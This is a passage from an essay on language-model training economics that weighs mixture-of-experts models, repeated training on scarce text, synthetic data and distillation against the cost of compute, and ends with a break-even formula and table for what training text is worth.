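A mixture-of-experts model separates those two quantities. In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer, a block that processes tokens one at a time and holds a large share of the parameters. In the mixture-of-experts design that *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes, each layer has a pool of feed-forward networks called experts. A small router scores the experts for every token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores, and the layer combines their outputs. Different tokens may go to different experts, so a large batch can use all of them.

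Both rules then apply to the active parameters only. The K2-Horizon family includes two models of nearly the same total size, about 35 and 37 billion parameters. The dense model uses 32 billion for each token and the other uses 4.7 billion, so the second needs about a seventh as many operations to train on the same text or answer the same question. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. It has 40 times as many parameters as Chinchilla but needs only about 1.5 times as many operations per token. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues noted evidence that the benefits of routing shrink in very large models. Developers have continued to use it, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses routing even in the few feed-forward layers that were dense in the previous version.

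The idle parameters in a mixture-of-experts model still take up memory. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) also points out that these models are harder to serve, because different tokens use weights stored in different places and heavily used experts can become a bottleneck.

An idle parameter also adds less to performance than a parameter in a dense model. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) cites a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active, that performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion on the same amount of text. If that ratio held for larger models, it would cut the compute in every row of the cost table, including Chinchilla's, by a factor of about 2.8. Matching Chinchilla on a quarter of the text would still take nearly four times as much compute as matching it on the full text,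 and the token floor would not change.

The floor would move only if mixtures of experts learned more from each token than any dense network can. On fresh text they do better than dense models with the same number of active parameters, but they seem to need more text before this advantage appears. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), mixtures with 20 million active parameters did worse than dense models after 400 million training tokens and better after 2 billion.

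Mixture models are weakest when they reread a small corpus, as any large network with a person's supply of words would have to do. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained dense and mixture models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters. They held the total number of training tokens at 20 per active parameter and varied how much of that total was repetition. The dense models got slightly worse at eight repeats. The mixtures had already deteriorated at four, and by 32 they had fallen behind the dense models. The damage depended on total parameters, so a mixture with 80 million active parameters and about 200 million in total behaved much like a dense model with 200 million.

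These results are less bad for the smallest models. At 80 million active parameters, training used 1.6 billion tokens in total, so four repeats means 400 million different tokens. That is the upper human budget, and the mixtures were still ahead there. At 1 billion active parameters, the model would have to train on the same corpus 50 times, well past the point where the dense models pulled ahead.

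Jha and colleagues trace part of the problem to the router, whose assignments settle early in training. After that, each expert trains repeatedly on the same small share of the corpus. With 128 experts and four chosen per token, the average expert would get only 12.5 million of a person's 400 million tokens, and it would overfit to them. Strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, let the mixtures beat dense models even at 64 repeats, but no method did as well as fresh text. Mixtures of experts make a large network affordable, but present evidence suggests they make the shortage of text harder to deal with.

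### The case that sample efficiency does not matter

Many people who build these systems think the extrapolation doesn't matter. In his talk, Kaplan puts the learning gap between people and AI systems at about a thousandfold or more, but dismisses it because "capability is what matters in terms of impact". Amodei took the same view in his 2023 interview. If a model can do the work, its users have little reason to care how many web pages it was trained on.

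The economic argument behind this is that developers can copy a model once it has learned, whereas each person has to be educated from scratch. Kaplan estimates that the hardware needed to train a powerful system could run at least millions of copies of it. By the cost rules, training Chinchilla took as many operations as running it on 4.2 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times what a well-read teenager has met. If 10,000 copies each handled as many words as the teenager has met, the inefficient training would only double the total computation.

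The record since then mostly supports Kaplan and Amodei. Both said data might run short but did not expect a shortage to stop progress. Kaplan put training sets at the time at about 10 trillion words, or some 13 trillion tokens. Qwen 3's training set later reached 36 trillion tokens, without anyone first having to work out how people learn from so few words.

But the argument assumes that more text is always available at a negligible price. Sardana and colleagues say so, describing their setting as "data rich but compute constrained". The extrapolation to human-sized corpora concerns the opposite case, where text is limited and compute is plentiful.

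### Where text is the scarce resource

Kaplan put the whole human-written internet at about 10¹⁵ words, a hundred times the largest training sets at the time. Most of that is not worth training on. Jha and colleagues note that one widely used filter keeps only 2.4 per cent of a raw web collection of 280 trillion tokens. The same share of Kaplan's internet would be about 31 trillion tokens, slightly less than Qwen 3's training set. This estimate is very rough, and a looser filter would raise it. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, training once on unfiltered text worked better than training 32 times on strictly filtered text, and they expect something in between to work best. Even so, the supply of easily available text no longer looks a hundred times larger than the amount needed for training.

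Developers have started to generate text instead. The tracker lists more than 8 trillion generated tokens in the 17-trillion-token training set of Arcee's model Trinity Large. Nvidia used a small Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters to rephrase web pages for its Nemotron 3 Nano. At $10 per 10¹⁸ operations, a model of that size writes a million tokens for about 6 cents, or about $3 if the chips run at only 1 per cent of their top speed. The text is cheap but no longer free, and a rephrased page adds little to the original.

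Little text has ever been written about some skills. Kaplan concedes that the easiest work to automate is low-stakes work with plenty of data, such as art and programming, and suggests that nursing might come last. Amodei told Patel that data for robotics is hard to get. If sample efficiency determines which jobs AI can do first, it must matter to AI's impact.

For a smaller example, suppose a firm's thousand employees each write 2,000 words a day for 250 days a year. They would produce about 650 million tokens a year and need almost 300 years to write 188 billion, the floor for Chinchilla's loss. In practice, a developer would start from a model already trained on web text, which greatly reduces the new text needed, as the Stanford experiment with mathematical text showed. Plentiful general text can therefore partly make up for scarce specialized text, and this is probably the best practical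 answer to the objection. It works less well when the specialized skill has little in common with anything on the web.

Distillation weakens the objection that a large network is expensive to run. A developer can train the large network once and distil it into a small one. In the Stanford experiments, the small network kept most of the gain. The developers of K2-Horizon already use several teachers to refine their 0.9-billion-parameter model. A trillion-parameter teacher would need only a hundredth as many operations to write 100 billion tokens for its student as to serve 10 trillion tokens itself.

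### What a token has to cost

All this can be put into one formula. Let c be the price of an operation and p the price of a fresh training token. The total cost of a model is then

c(6ND + 2NS) + pD.

Compare a balanced model, with N₀ parameters and D₀ tokens, to a larger one with N₁ parameters that reaches the same loss on D₁ tokens. The larger model saves D₀ − D₁ tokens and needs more operations. It is the cheaper choice when

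p > c × [6(N₁D₁ − N₀D₀) + 2S(N₁ − N₀)] / (D₀ − D₁).

A network with 170 billion parameters matches Chinchilla on half the text, saving 700 billion tokens. Training it takes 1.3 × 10²³ more operations, which cost about $1.3 million. Leaving aside the cost of serving, the larger network is therefore cheaper to build if text costs more than about $1.80 per million tokens, or 24 cents for a book of 100,000 words. A publisher would probably charge more than that. With the original 2022 constants, the break-even price is about $7.60 per million tokens.

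If the larger network itself has to serve 10 trillion tokens, the extra running cost is about $20 million, which raises the break-even price to $31 per million tokens. Distilling it into a network of Chinchilla's size would remove most of that extra cost, but would add the expense of training the smaller network and lose a little quality.

Each further cut in text is worth making only if the price of text is much higher. The table gives the break-even price for each cut, counting only training costs.

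| Cut in training tokens | Extra cost of training | Break-even price per million tokens | Price of a 100,000-word book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion to 700 billion | $1.3 million | $1.80 | $0.24 |
| 700 billion to 350 billion | $15 million | $42 | $5.50 |
| 350 billion to 280 billion | $34 million | $490 | $64 |
| 280 billion to 233 billion | $190 million | $4,100 | $540 |
| 233 billion to 200 billion | $7.1 billion | $210,000 | $28,000 |

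If a developer could get new text only by paying writers 10 cents a word, a million tokens would cost about $77,000. At that price, it would make sense to cut the text to a sixth of Chinchilla's, but not to a seventh. Below the token floor, a larger network isn't justified however much text costs.

The sums are far smaller for the modest target, the loss of a 100-million-parameter model trained on 2 billion tokens. Training that model costs about $12. The 17-billion-parameter network that should match it on 400 million tokens costs about $410 to train for a single pass, so it is the less expensive choice if the other 1.6 billion tokens would cost more than 25 cents per million, or 3 cents a book. For a language in which only 400 million tokens exist, the rest can't be bought, and an extra $400 is a trivial sum for doing without them. The larger network would cost 170 times as much to run,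 which is a good reason to distil it. The prediction that it would match the smaller model lies just outside the range of ratios that anyone has tested, but a research group could afford to train the network and check.
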